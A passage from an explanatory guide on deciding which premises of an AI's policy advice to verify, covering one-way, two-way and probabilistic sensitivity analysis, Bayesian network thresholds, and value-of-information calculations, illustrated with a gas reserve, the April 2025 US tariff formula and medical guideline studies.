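The loss from a cut has the longest bar, but the government should build the reserve at every value in the bar's range. Economists could take months to improve this estimate and learn much more about the investment's value without changing the decision. The bar for r is about a third shorter, but it crosses zero, which means some values of r would reverse the recommendation, so asking engineers about the pipes is a better use of the time.

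However, the bar for L stops just short of zero. It would have crossed zero if the experts had put the lowest plausible loss at 6.5 billion euros. A tornado diagram is only as reliable as its ranges, and an AI that is too confident in its estimates will also make the ranges too narrow.

### When several estimates are slightly wrong

One-way analysis can make a recommendation look safer than it is. Suppose the true values are p = 0.25, L = 9 and r = 0.50. None of them is past its own threshold, and correcting any one of them alone would leave the advice unchanged. But together they give:

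0.25 × 9 × 0.50 − 1.2 = −0.075 billion euros

If the AI has overestimated p, L and r by about 15 per cent each, the advice flips and the government should not build. A single overestimate would have to be 50 per cent to do the same. Small errors in all three are quite likely if the AI leaned towards building from the start, because it may then have been a little too optimistic in every estimate.

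Two-way sensitivity analysis changes two inputs together. This table shows the net benefit in billions of euros for different values of p and r, with L and C at the AI's figures:

| | r = 0.40 | r = 0.50 | r = 0.60 | r = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p = 0.20** | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| **p = 0.25** | −0.20 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.55 |
| **p = 0.30** | 0 | +0.30 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| **p = 0.35** | +0.20 | +0.55 | +0.90 | +1.25 |

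The threshold is now the curve p × r = 0.12 instead of a single number. At p = 0.25 and r = 0.50, the reserve is still worth building, but only by 50 million euros, and lowering L from 10 to 9 billion reverses the recommendation. Two-way analysis can therefore also miss a reversal that requires errors in three inputs. It also gets tedious, since a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs.

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once. The analyst assigns probabilities to the possible values of each input, draws a value for each at random and calculates the net benefit, then repeats this thousands of times. The share of repetitions in which the net benefit is negative is the chance that the reserve would be a mistake.

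The gas reserve example can be worked out by hand. Suppose C is certain; p is 0.15, 0.30 or 0.45; L is 7, 10 or 13; and r is 0.45, 0.60 or 0.75. Each middle value has a probability of 50 per cent, and the values on either side have 25 per cent each. If the inputs are independent, the combinations with a negative net benefit have a total probability of 17/64, or about 27 per cent. Combinations with p = 0.15 account for 15/64, which is a good reason to check p first. The other 2/64 comes from L = 7 and r = 0.45 occurring together when p is at the AI's estimate of 0.30. Neither L nor r is past its threshold there, so a one-way analysis would miss this case.

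The average net benefit is still +0.6 billion euros, so the government should build if it has to decide today. Whether a 27 per cent chance of being wrong justifies further checks depends on what the mistake would cost.

### When the estimates depend on each other

Inputs are often related, and multiplying their averages can then give the wrong threshold even when each average is right. Suppose a supply cut is equally likely to be short or long. A short cut would cost 5 billion euros, and the reserve would prevent 80 per cent of that loss. A long cut would cost 15 billion, but the reserve would run out and prevent only 40 per cent. The average loss is 10 billion and the average share prevented is 60 per cent, as the AI estimated. Multiplying these averages gives the AI's saving of 6 billion. But the reserve would save 4 billion in a short cut and 6 billion in a long one, which averages 5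 billion. The net benefit therefore falls to 0.30 × 5 − 1.2 = +0.3 billion, and the threshold for p rises from 0.20 to 0.24.

Pieters and colleagues found a larger error in a published model of typhoid vaccination. For Uganda, they compared no vaccination with two programmes that vaccinate babies at nine months. One programme added a catch-up campaign for children up to age 5, and the other added one for children up to age 15. The best choice depended on the probability that a person with typhoid ends up in hospital. In the one-way analysis, no vaccination was best below 9.2 per cent and the larger campaign was best above it, so the smaller campaign was never the best option. In the probabilistic analysis, the smaller campaign became the best option at 6.0 per cent and the larger one at 7.4 per cent. If the true figure were 8 per cent, a health ministry that relied on the one-way result would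 wrongly decide not to vaccinate.

The one-way method failed because it set the other inputs to their averages. This is harmless when the inputs are independent and the result changes in a straight line with each of them, as in the gas formula. But the typhoid model simulated how the infection spreads, so its results did not change in a straight line with its inputs.

The full probabilistic analysis took more than three minutes for each threshold, even in a reduced form. Pieters and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve to their existing simulation results, which took less than a second and gave nearly the same thresholds, 6.1 and 7.2 per cent. For the length of the illness, an input that hardly affected the choice, this method gave a threshold whose margin of error covered almost every plausible value, and a checker should ignore any threshold with a margin that wide.

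### The US tariff formula of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) published the method in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*. For each country with which the United States had a trade deficit, it calculated the tariff that was supposed to bring the deficit to zero:

Rate = (imports − exports) ÷ (ε × φ × imports)

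Here ε is how strongly imports fall when their price rises, and φ is the pass-through, the share of a tariff that ends up in import prices. USTR set ε at 4 and φ at 0.25. Their product is 1, so the rate is the deficit divided by imports. The government then charged half of this rate, or 10 per cent if that was higher.

Two days later the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, argued in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) that φ should be about 0.945. USTR had cited a study by the economist Alberto Cavallo and colleagues, which found that earlier tariffs had a mixed effect on retail prices but passed almost fully into import prices. The official document supports the criticism, because it defines φ as the pass-through to import prices but justifies the figure of 0.25 with a sentence about retail prices. Cavallo said it was not clear that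 USTR had used his findings properly, according to Axios' *Trump tariffs based on massive error, conservative think tank says* (2025).

The reference was real and the mistake was in what the number measured, so a check like the one Australian officials made after the Deloitte scandal could have marked the reference "Accurate".

With φ at 0.945, ε × φ is 3.78 and every calculated rate falls to about a quarter of its original value. AEI listed 57 countries and territories with announced tariffs above the 10 per cent minimum. Only 12 of them would have stayed above it after the correction, and the other 45 would all have had the same 10 per cent tariff.

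The tariff on each country falls to the minimum once φ reaches a threshold, which is the announced tariff in per cent divided by 40. The threshold is 0.50 for the European Union, 0.60 for Japan, 0.85 for China and 1.15 for Vietnam. Pass-through figures of 0.80 and 0.945 both exceed the thresholds for the European Union and Japan, so an official could see that those tariffs were too high by the government's own method without knowing the exact figure. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) later measured the pass-through of the 2025 tariffs at between 80 and 100 per cent, with 90 per cent as their main estimate. China's threshold lies within this range, so the exact figure determines whether its tariff falls to the minimum.

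AEI changed only one input, but the other was also open to doubt. USTR wrote that recent evidence put ε near 2 in the long run, and that it had chosen a higher value "to be conservative", since a higher ε gives lower tariffs. Changing both inputs gives these approximate tariffs:

| ε | φ | Vietnam | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 (as announced) | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.945 (AEI's correction) | 12% | 10% | 10% |
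| 2 | 0.25 | 92% | 68% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.945 | 24% | 18% | 11% |

If both numbers were wrong, the errors partly cancelled, and the announced tariffs were about twice as high as they should have been, rather than four times. AEI was right about φ, but its corrected tariffs are only as reliable as the ε of 4 it took from the government.

The formula also assumes that a trade deficit measures unfair barriers, and changing φ or ε does not test that assumption. AEI rejected it too, because deficits also depend on things like investment flows and geography. Yotov (2026) accepted the aim of balancing trade with each country but derived the necessary tariffs from economic theory and detailed data on demand. These tariffs were significantly lower than the announced ones for most countries.

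### Arguments made of linked probabilities

The AI's 30 per cent chance of a supply cut may come from a longer argument. For example, the supplier may be short of money, which makes a quarrel over prices more likely, which in turn makes a cut more likely. Analysts can represent such an argument as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it directly influences. Each event has a table of its probabilities given the events that point to it, so even a small network can contain dozens of numbers.

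The computer scientists Chan and Darwiche (2002), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, worked out which of these numbers can change a conclusion. One of their examples is a building where somebody has seen smoke, but nobody has reported people leaving. The network puts the chance of a fire at 25 per cent. Suppose an expert thinks it should be at least 50. If x is the probability of smoke when there is no fire, and all the other numbers stay fixed, then:

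Chance of fire = 0.003165 ÷ (0.9684x + 0.003165)

In the network, x is 0.01, which makes the left side 25 per cent. The left side reaches 50 per cent when x falls to a threshold of about 0.003. Chan and Darwiche's program, SamIam, calculates such a threshold for every number in the network in roughly the time it takes to answer one ordinary question.

The program found five numbers that could each be changed to raise the chance of fire to 50 per cent; changing any other number alone could not. Two of the changes were sensible: lowering x to 0.3 per cent, or raising the general probability of a fire from 1 to 3 per cent. The other three were absurd. One required people to leave the building 92 per cent of the time when there was no alarm. The expert therefore had only two numbers to check.

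Chan and Darwiche also proved a limit that holds for every Bayesian network. It is stated in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. If an analyst changes the probability of a yes-or-no event, the odds of the conclusion change by at most the same factor as the odds of that event. Raising a conclusion's probability from 25 to 50 per cent triples its odds, so the analyst would have to change the event's odds by a factor of at least three.

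This makes it possible to rule out premises without building the network. The advice on the gas reserve flips if the chance of a cut falls from 30 to 20 per cent, which divides its odds by about 1.7. If a premise has a probability of 50 per cent, correcting it cannot flip the advice unless the true figure is below about 37 or above about 63 per cent. For a premise with a probability of 2 per cent, the limits are 1.2 and 3.4 per cent. A change from 2 to 4 per cent can therefore matter more than a change from 50 to 60, though readers tend to overlook it. A figure outside these limits may still leave the advice unchanged, because the limits only show which changes are too small to flip it.

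In a later paper, Chan and Darwiche (2004), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, allowed several numbers to change together. Their example is a network that predicts pregnancy from three tests. The blood test is positive, the urine test is negative and the probability of pregnancy is 90 per cent. How accurate would the blood test have to be to raise this to 95 per cent? At present it gives a false positive for 10 per cent of women who are not pregnant and a false negative for 30 per cent of those who are. The changes in these two rates must satisfy:

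−0.1061 × (change in false positives) − 0.0076 × (change in false negatives) ≥ 0.0053

Reducing the false positive rate to 5 per cent would reverse the recommendation, but reducing only the false negative rate would not, even if it fell to zero. Smaller improvements in both would also reverse it, for instance to 5.8 per cent false positives and 19.1 per cent false negatives. A one-point change in the false positive rate has about 14 times the effect of a one-point change in the false negative rate, because the blood test was positive and what matters most is how often a positive result is wrong. Similarly, if the AI predicts a supply cut because an intelligence source has warned of one, a checker should find out how often the source has raised false alarms before asking how many real cuts it missed.

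The paper also gives an example in which one-way analysis is misleading. In the fire network, when there is smoke and people are leaving, the probability that somebody has tampered with the alarm is 2.87 per cent. No change to a single entry in the alarm's probability table can reduce this to 1 per cent, which makes the table look irrelevant, but changing several entries together can. Searching for such combinations across several tables soon requires a lot of computation, because the work grows with the size of every table added.

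### Threshold analysis of medical guidelines

Researchers already use threshold analysis to test treatment recommendations. The evidence usually comes from a network meta-analysis, which combines trials that each compared only some of the treatments. If one trial compared treatment A with B and another compared B with C, the analysis can estimate how A compares with C. A flawed trial can therefore affect the ranking of treatments it did not include.

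Guideline developers often use GRADE to rate the quality of evidence from high to very low. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (Caldwell, Ades and colleagues, 2016) tested whether low ratings identify the evidence that could change a recommendation. For two published analyses, it calculated how biased each comparison would have to be for a different treatment to come out best. Three of the 10 comparisons of weight-loss diets and 6 of the 16 comparisons of osteoporosis drugs could plausibly be biased enough to change the result. These comparisons were no more likely than the others to have low ratings.

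In the diet analysis, low-fat programmes came first and low-carbohydrate ones a close second. The evidence comparing low-carbohydrate diets with a programme called LEARN had a low GRADE rating, but it would have had to be wrong by 4.5 kilograms to change the recommendation. For three other comparisons, an error of about 1 kilogram was enough. These are only two analyses, and the results depend on how much bias counts as plausible. Caldwell and colleagues admitted that their limit for the osteoporosis drugs was probably too generous. Still, the findings suggest that an AI's weakest evidence is not always the best to check first.

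Caldwell and colleagues found the thresholds by changing the data in small steps and rerunning the analysis each time. *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta-analysis* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2017) replaced this with a formula, which divides the best treatment's lead over a rival by how much that lead shrinks when one result changes by one unit. The same calculation works for the gas reserve. Its lead over doing nothing is 0.6 billion euros, and the lead shrinks by 0.06 billion for each percentage point that the chance of a cut falls, so the recommendation reverses if the chance falls by more than ten points.

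Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2019), in *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE*, applied the method to evidence behind two guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). They chose treatments by effectiveness alone, but NICE also considered cost, so their results do not show how robust NICE's published advice was.

The first guideline, on social anxiety, drew on 100 studies of 41 treatments. Group cognitive behavioural therapy with the drug phenelzine ranked first. Trials had directly compared 84 pairs of treatments, and only 5 of these comparisons could change the choice if they were wrong by less than 0.8 standard deviations (0.8 is conventionally a large effect). In all five cases, the new choice would be cognitive therapy, which ranked second. Phillippo and colleagues also tested an error shared by all the psychological treatments, because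 patients know whether they are receiving therapy and trials may therefore exaggerate its benefits. The exaggeration would have to be at least 1.54 standard deviations to change the result, and an exaggeration that large would mean that most of these treatments are harmful.

The second guideline, on preventing migraine, was much less secure. The evidence came from 11 studies of 8 treatments, and the rule was to recommend any treatment that prevented at least half a headache day a month and came within half a day of the best one. Three drugs qualified. A change of 0.09 days a month, or about two hours, in one comparison with placebo would have added a fourth. Bias was unlikely to cause such an error, because trials tend to exaggerate a drug's benefit and this error would have had to understate it. But the trials were imprecise enough that chance alone could have caused it.

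Other researchers have since used the method outside drug treatment. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* examined ways to prevent home accidents among children under five. The recommendation on preventing falls was robust, but a small change in the evidence could change the recommendation on preventing poisoning.

The migraine analysis also showed which studies to check first. Only two of the 11 had estimates that might plausibly change enough to remove a recommended drug from the list. One had no known serious flaws, but the other, published in 2004, had a high risk of bias because patients dropped out. Phillippo and colleagues recommended investigating it further.

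## What is it worth to check a premise before deciding?

A threshold shows a minister how wrong an estimate would have to be to change the advice, but not how much to spend on finding out whether the estimate is that wrong. That depends on how likely the check is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be. Decision analysts combine the two in one figure, the value of information, measured in the same units as the decision's outcomes, such as euros or weeks of life.

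The method comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard called the idea "clairvoyance", according to *The value of perfect information for the problem* (Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano, 2024). The value of perfect information is the most that someone who judges by average results should pay a clairvoyant to answer a question truthfully before the decision.

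Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano use an old textbook example. A company owns land with a one-in-four chance of containing oil. Drilling would make $700,000 if there is oil and lose $100,000 if there is none, for an average gain of $100,000. Another firm has offered $90,000 for the land, so the company should drill. If the company could find out for certain whether there was oil before deciding, it would drill only if there was and otherwise sell, for an average gain of 0.25 × 700,000 + 0.75 × 90,000 = $242,500. This is $142,500 more than the average gain from drilling without that knowledge, and the difference is called the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

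They think this is too much to pay for a decision that the company makes only once, because drilling would settle the question for $100,000. They would cap the price at $90,000 so that selling the land always covers it. But a company that drills a dry hole also loses the sale. If it paid $142,500 for the answer and the land was dry, it would be down $52,500 after selling, compared with $100,000 if it had drilled without checking. Even a cautious owner might therefore pay more than $90,000. The objection does show that the calculation assumes only the average matters, so a firm that a single loss could bankrupt would need a different one.

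### The value of checking one premise

A government can rarely learn everything before it acts, so it needs a value for each premise separately. The value of perfect information on a premise, or EVPPI, is the expected gain from learning that premise exactly before deciding. Brennan, Kharroubi and colleagues (2007), in *Calculating partial expected value of perfect information via Monte Carlo sampling*, give a definition that amounts to this:

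EVPPI(x) = E_x[ max_d E(NB_d | x) ] − max_d E(NB_d)

Here x is the premise, d is an option, NB_d is the net benefit of option d, and E is an average over whatever is still unknown. The first term is the average net benefit, over all the values x might have, if the government learns x and then picks the best option. The second term is the average net benefit if the government has to pick one option without learning x.

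If x has a value at which the current choice is still the best, learning it gains nothing. All the gain comes from the other values, so, as Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, point out, the formula reduces to a simple product:

EVPPI = chance of a flip × average loss avoided when a flip occurs

Suppose experts replace each of the AI's four figures for the gas reserve with the possibilities below. The four estimates are independent and each averages to the AI's figure, so the reserve's expected net benefit is still 600 million euros.

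| Estimate | Possible values (chances) | Value that flips the advice | Loss avoided | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cut, p | 0.1 (1/4), 0.3 (1/2), 0.5 (1/4) | 0.1 | 600 million euros | 150 million euros |
| Share of the loss prevented, r | 0.2 (1/5), 0.7 (4/5) | 0.2 | 600 million | 120 million |
| Loss from a cut, L | 8 (1/4), 10 (1/2), 12 (1/4) billion euros | None | – | 0 |
| Cost of the reserve, C | 1.0 (2/3), 1.6 (1/3) billion euros | None | – | 0 |

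If p is 0.1, the net benefit of building is 0.1 × 10 × 0.60 − 1.2 = −0.6 billion euros. A government that knew this would not build, and would avoid a loss of 600 million euros. The chance of learning this is one in four, so checking p is worth 150 million euros. If r is 0.2, the net benefit is again negative, at 0.30 × 10 × 0.2 − 1.2 = −0.6 billion euros, but the chance of learning this is only one in five, so checking r is worth 120 million euros.

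A check that cannot change the decision is worth nothing to that decision, however much people learn from it. If economists established that a supply cut would cost 8 billion euros, the expected net benefit would fall from 600 to 240 million, but the government would still build. It would also build if the reserve turned out to cost 1.6 billion, which would leave a net benefit of 200 million. The finance ministry may want the exact cost for its budget, but that is a separate reason to check it. The thresholds alone would not have shown that the checks differ in value, because p, L and r are all one third away from theirs. The values differ because the experts think that p and r could be past their thresholds and that L could not.

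These zeros apply to learning L or C alone, and a premise can gain value when officials check it together with others. Learning all four estimates at once would be worth about 222 million euros, because building turns out to be a mistake with a probability of 37.5 per cent across the 36 combinations of values, and the average mistake costs about 591 million. This overall EVPI is an upper limit on what checking the estimates can be worth. If a consultancy offered to verify all four for 250 million, the government should refuse, even if it was certain that the results would be correct.

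The chance of a mistake can be misleading by itself. Suppose the government also has to choose between two sites for the reserve, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the AI recommended the worse one. If the wrong site would cost an extra 5 million euros on average, finding out which is better is worth only 2 million. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2017), in *A Review of Methods for Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*, make the same point about medical treatments, that there is little value in agonising over a choice if a mistake would do little harm. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, argued that older measures of sensitivity can greatly overstate how much a decision depends on its inputs, because they count how often the decision would change but ignore that the gain from changing it is often small.

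A check is worth most when the options are nearly tied. If the expected cost of the reserve were 1.8 billion euros, building and doing nothing would be equally good on present information, and learning p would be worth 300 million. If the expected cost were 0.6 billion or less, learning p would be worth nothing, because the government should build even at p = 0.1.

These values are the most the government should pay for an immediate answer. Suppose the 30 per cent chance of a cut is spread evenly over the next ten years, and the government counts only those years. Waiting a year for an answer would then cost a tenth of the reserve's expected saving whenever the government goes on to build. That cost averages more than 160 million euros for either p or r, so neither check would be worth a year's delay. A month's delay would cost about 14 million euros, so either check could easily be worth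 the wait.

### Calculating the value in a larger model

The gas reserve calculation changed one estimate and left the others at their averages. As with thresholds, this shortcut is exact for the gas formula, but Brennan and colleagues show that it can be badly wrong when inputs are related or the model is curved. The standard alternative is to run one simulation inside another. The computer picks a value for the premise, draws the other inputs thousands of times, finds the best option for that value, and repeats this with other values. In the models that Brennan and colleagues tested, 100 values with 500 draws each were enough to find the rough size of the answer.

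Newer methods can reuse the random draws from an ordinary probabilistic sensitivity analysis. Heath and colleagues describe one that an analyst could carry out in a spreadsheet:

1. List the draws, with the value of the premise and the net benefit of each option in every draw.
2. Sort the list by the value of the premise.
3. Cut it into groups of neighbouring draws.
4. Average each option's net benefit within each group, and keep the highest average.
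5. Average the figures kept, and subtract the net benefit of the option that is best over the whole list.

The result depends on the number of groups. With a single group it is always zero, and with one draw per group it is the overall EVPI instead of the value of the one premise. Heath and colleagues preferred a related method that fits a smooth curve through the draws, and mentioned a free web application for it. They wrote that health economists had been slow to adopt value-of-information analysis, partly because the calculations used to take so long.

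### Checks that can be wrong

Nobody can tell the government the exact chance of a supply cut. The expected gain from a check that can be wrong is called the expected value of sample information (EVSI). Ades, Lu and Claxton (2004) report in *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations in Medical Decision Modeling* that medical researchers have proposed using EVSI to decide how many patients a trial needs. To calculate it, an analyst works out how each possible result of the check would change the estimates, which option would then be best, and how much better that option would be than the current choice.

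Suppose a panel of specialists studies the gas supplier and reports whether p is "low", meaning 0.1. If the panel is right 80 per cent of the time, it has a 0.8 chance of saying "low" when p is 0.1 and a 0.2 chance when it is not. For a panel that is right 90 per cent of the time, these chances are 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Right 80 per cent of the time | Right 90 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the panel reports "low" | 35 per cent | 30 per cent |
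| Chance that p is 0.1 after that report | 57 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Average value of p after that report | 0.214 | 0.167 |
| Net benefit of building after that report | +86 million euros | −200 million euros |
| Value of the check | 0 | 60 million euros |

The weaker panel is worth nothing, because the government should build the reserve whatever the panel reports. After a report of "low", the reserve is more likely than not to be a mistake, but p might still be 0.3 or 0.5, and the gains in those cases are large enough to keep the average above zero. The better panel changes the advice 30 per cent of the time and avoids an average loss of 200 million euros when it does, so it is worth 60 million. That is the 135 million it would save on average by stopping bad reserves, minus the 75 million it would lose by stopping good ones.

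A panel of this kind has to be right more than five times in six to be worth anything. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general result of this sort in 1984: small amounts of information are almost always worth nothing, because weak signals do not change the best action (*Free Information Acquisition*, 2023). People may not notice this when they buy information. Ugarov et al. (2026) report in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* that survey respondents would pay for medical tests with little or no diagnostic value, although they were not spending real money.

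The ranking of the premises can therefore change once we account for the accuracy of the available checks. An exact answer about p is worth more than an exact answer about r. But if engineers can measure r exactly by testing the pipes, their test is worth 120 million euros, twice as much as the better panel's report on p, and should come first. The panel would have to be right about 97 per cent of the time for its report to be worth as much as the test.

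Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, give a more extreme example. A regulator must decide whether producers may use a solvent called dichloromethane to remove caffeine from coffee. The cancer risk to a coffee drinker is the amount of coffee drunk, times the concentration of the solvent, times its potency in causing cancer. On present information, the solvent would cause an expected 21 cancers per million drinkers and the substitute process 8.3, so the regulator should ban the solvent. The table shows how many expected cancers per million drinkers each check would prevent:

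| Estimate to check | Perfect answer | Imperfect study |
|---|---|---|
| Potency of the solvent | 6.4 | 0.0065 |
| Concentration in coffee | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| Amount of coffee drunk | 0.16 | 0.10 |

Potency is by far the most uncertain of the three, but it falls from first place to last because it is also the hardest to measure. The drop is this large because the example assumes that the potency study's typical error is a factor of ten billion, which is extreme and makes the study almost useless. A more precise study would do better, but the example shows why a checker should ask how well anyone can measure a premise before prioritizing it for being uncertain.

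Hammitt and Shlyakhter also prove a rule that helps catch mistakes in such calculations. Before a check, the average of the estimates it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the present estimate. With the better panel, the average value of p has a 30 per cent chance of falling to 0.167 and a 70 per cent chance of rising to 0.357, which gives a weighted average of 0.30. So if an official already expects the engineers to report a lower r than the AI did, the official should lower the estimate of r before paying for the test.

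### A cancer treatment decision

Felli and Hazen tried the method on a published medical decision. In *Decision Analysis of Treatment Options in Pyriform Sinus Carcinoma*, Plante, Piccirillo and Sofferman (1987) had compared treatments for an advanced cancer of the lower throat. They measured results in quality-adjusted weeks, which count a week in poor health as less than a full week. Surgery followed by radiation had the highest expected result, 108 weeks, and radiation alone had the lowest.

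Plante and colleagues had also varied some of their estimates, one or two at a time, and drawn graphs to see when another treatment became best. They judged the choice quite sensitive to how much the added radiation improves a patient's chance of surviving free of disease, and somewhat sensitive to the death rate from surgery, disease-free survival after surgery, and the quality of life after surgery and after radiation.

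Felli and Hazen gave most of the uncertain estimates a probability distribution. In nearly every case, the original estimate was the most likely value, and 95 per cent of the probability lay within the range that Plante and colleagues had considered plausible. Felli and Hazen then used random draws to calculate the value of learning the true figure behind each estimate. Learning all of them would add 6.066 quality-adjusted weeks, or 5.62 per cent of the original 108. None of the five estimates that Plante and colleagues had judged sensitive was worth more than about 1.3 weeks by itself. The most valuable one to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which Plante and colleagues had not judged sensitive.

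This is weaker evidence against threshold analysis than it seems, because Felli and Hazen themselves report that Plante and colleagues did not vary survival after radiation alone in their graphs. The graphs therefore could not show whether the choice was sensitive to that number. An ordinary threshold analysis of it might have caught the problem.

The high value may also depend heavily on the distribution Felli and Hazen chose. They spread 2.5 per cent of the probability between the top of the plausible range and the highest possible value, which for a survival rate is 100 per cent. Radiation alone was the least favoured treatment, so it would need a much higher survival rate to become the best one. Much of the value of checking this estimate could therefore come from survival rates that the original authors considered implausible.

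Whether 1.3 weeks is a lot depends on the number of patients. Felli and Hazen called values of this size marginal at best, but left the final judgment to the person deciding. They may be right for a single patient. Brennan and colleagues note that health economists usually multiply the value per patient by the number of patients the decision affects. One extra week each for 1,000 patients adds up to about 19 years of healthy life, which could easily justify a study.

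### Where the probabilities come from

The main objection to the method is that somebody has to supply the probabilities, and the answer depends on them. For example, an earlier set of distributions for the gas reserve had the same averages as the ones here, but p could fall to 0.15 and r could fall to 0.45. With those figures, learning p is worth 75 million euros instead of 150 million, and learning r is worth nothing instead of 120 million. No record shows which set is right. If the AI that wrote the advice also supplies the distributions, its overconfidence will make checking its estimates look like a waste of money.

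Felli and Hazen count it as an advantage that the method forces people to put their beliefs into numbers early. An official who leaves r off the list of things to check is already acting as if r could not be low enough to matter. Writing that belief down as a probability lets an engineer challenge it, though it does not make the belief more accurate.

We can also work out how wrong the supplied probability would have to be to change the decision to check a premise. The error often has to be much larger than one that would change the premise's place in the ranking. Suppose the engineers' test of the pipes costs 2 million euros and r is either 0.2 or 0.7. If r is 0.2, the test saves the government 600 million euros, so it pays for itself as long as the chance that r is 0.2 is above 1 in 300. Experts who put that chance at 5 per cent and experts who put it at 40 per cent can therefore agree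 to order the test. They might still disagree about whether r is more valuable to learn than p, because r overtakes p only when the chance that r is 0.2 rises above about 26 per cent.

Overconfidence is the most likely error in the probabilities. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite experiments in which people gave ranges they were 98 per cent sure contained the true value, but 20 to 45 per cent of the true values fell outside. Physicists have also been overconfident. Differences between old and new measurements of physical constants that should have occurred in only 2 per cent of cases occurred in 10 to 40 per cent. Weather forecasters are an exception, because they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. People who estimate the chance that a supplier will cut off a country's gas have neither advantage.

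Ranges that are too narrow usually make a check look less valuable than it is. Hammitt and Shlyakhter measured this effect using 382 forecasts of US energy demand in 1990, which the Department of Energy had published with high and low figures between 1983 and 1987. They assumed that the loss from an error grows with its square. If the stated ranges are read as normal distributions, knowing the true demand would have been worth 668 times as much as those ranges implied. Most of this came from 67 forecasts that missed by more than ten times their stated uncertainty, and without them the factor was about 15. The factors would be smaller for the gas reserve, because the loss there grows in proportion to the error, not its square.

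Hammitt and Shlyakhter also show that more uncertainty does not always make a check more valuable. In one of their examples, a risky option turns out well only if an uncertain quantity is close to zero. Once the uncertainty is wide enough to make the safe option the better choice, widening it further makes a check less valuable, because the check is less likely to justify the risk. But if the results change in a straight line with the uncertain quantity, as in the gas formula, more uncertainty around the same average can never lower the value of learning it. So if the AI's average for r is about right and its range is too narrow, a calculated value of 120 million euros is a minimum. A calculated value of zero is much less reliable, because it may only mean that nobody considered a bad enough case. If the average itself is wrong, the calculated value could be too high or too low.

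One remedy is to use distributions that give more probability to extreme values. An ordinary bell curve puts 5 per cent of the probability more than two standard deviations from the average. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a curve that raises this to about 25 per cent, which fits past errors in physical measurements, and another that raises it to almost 50 per cent, for forecasts of population and energy use. For the energy forecasts, the second curve gave a value of information within a factor of about 1.5 of the true value when the 67 worst misses were excluded, but it was still too low by a factor of almost 50 when they were included.

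Another remedy is to ask several experts and combine their answers, though the method of combining them matters. Suppose two engineers each put the chance that r is 0.2 at 30 per cent and a third puts it at zero. A simple average gives 20 per cent, so the test of the pipes is worth 120 million euros. A geometric average, which multiplies the three probabilities together and takes the cube root, gives zero, so the test is worth nothing. If all three engineers put the chance at zero, every average is zero too. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also warn that experts who rely on the same literature may together know little more than one of them does. Similarly, an official who asks one language model the same question twenty times presumably learns little more than by asking it once.

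## How should a limited budget be divided among checks?

The obvious way to spend a verification budget is to rank the premises by what checking each one is worth and work down the list until the money runs out. This can go wrong because the values do not add up. In the gas reserve example, an exact answer about the chance of a cut, p, is worth 150 million euros, and an exact answer about the share of the loss prevented, r, is worth 120 million. Together they are worth 220 million, not 270 million. The table gives the net benefit of building in billions of euros, with the probability of each combination in brackets:

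| | r = 0.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **p = 0.1** | −1.0 (5%) | −0.5 (20%) |
| **p = 0.3** | −0.6 (10%) | +0.9 (40%) |
| **p = 0.5** | −0.2 (5%) | +2.3 (20%) |

A government that knows both numbers avoids all four losses, which saves 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.22 billion euros on average. Adding 150 and 120 million counts the top left case twice. In that case, either number alone would stop the project, so knowing the other saves nothing more.

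By contrast, learning only the loss from a cut, L, or only the cost of the reserve, C, is worth nothing, but learning both is worth about 13 million euros. There is a one in twelve chance that L is 8 billion and C is 1.6 billion, which would make the net benefit 0.30 × 8 × 0.60 − 1.6 = −0.16 billion. An official who ranked premises individually would have crossed both off the list. That mistake would matter little here, because checking L and C adds less than 2 million to the value of a plan that already covers p and r.

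It can also be expensive. A panel of specialists that is right 80 per cent of the time about whether p is 0.1 was worth nothing by itself. If the government hires two such panels and their mistakes are independent, both will report "low" 19 per cent of the time, and the government would lose an average of 347 million euros if it built after two such reports. The pair is therefore worth 66 million euros, slightly more than one panel that is right 90 per cent of the time. But if the panels read the same sources and make the same mistakes, the pair is worth nothing.

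### Checking one premise at a time

Officials can often wait for one result before paying for the next check. Suppose engineers measure r first. If they find 0.2, the government should not build, and p no longer matters because every figure in that column of the table is negative. If they find 0.7, checking p is worth 125 million euros because it has a one-in-four chance of avoiding a loss of 500 million. This approach gains 120 + 0.8 × 125 = 220 million, as much as making both checks at once, but the government pays for the second check only 80 per cent of the time.

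Checking p first also gains 220 million, and the government then needs to check r only 75 per cent of the time. Checking r first costs less on average if the fee for r is less than 80 per cent of the fee for p.

The result of one check can also make the next one not worth buying. The panel that is right 90 per cent of the time was worth 60 million euros on its own. Once the engineers have found that r is 0.7, it is worth only 10 million, because the reserve then looks so good that even a report of "low" leaves building and not building almost tied. Waiting a month for the panel would cost about 15 million if the risk of a cut is spread evenly over ten years, as before, so the government should go ahead without it.

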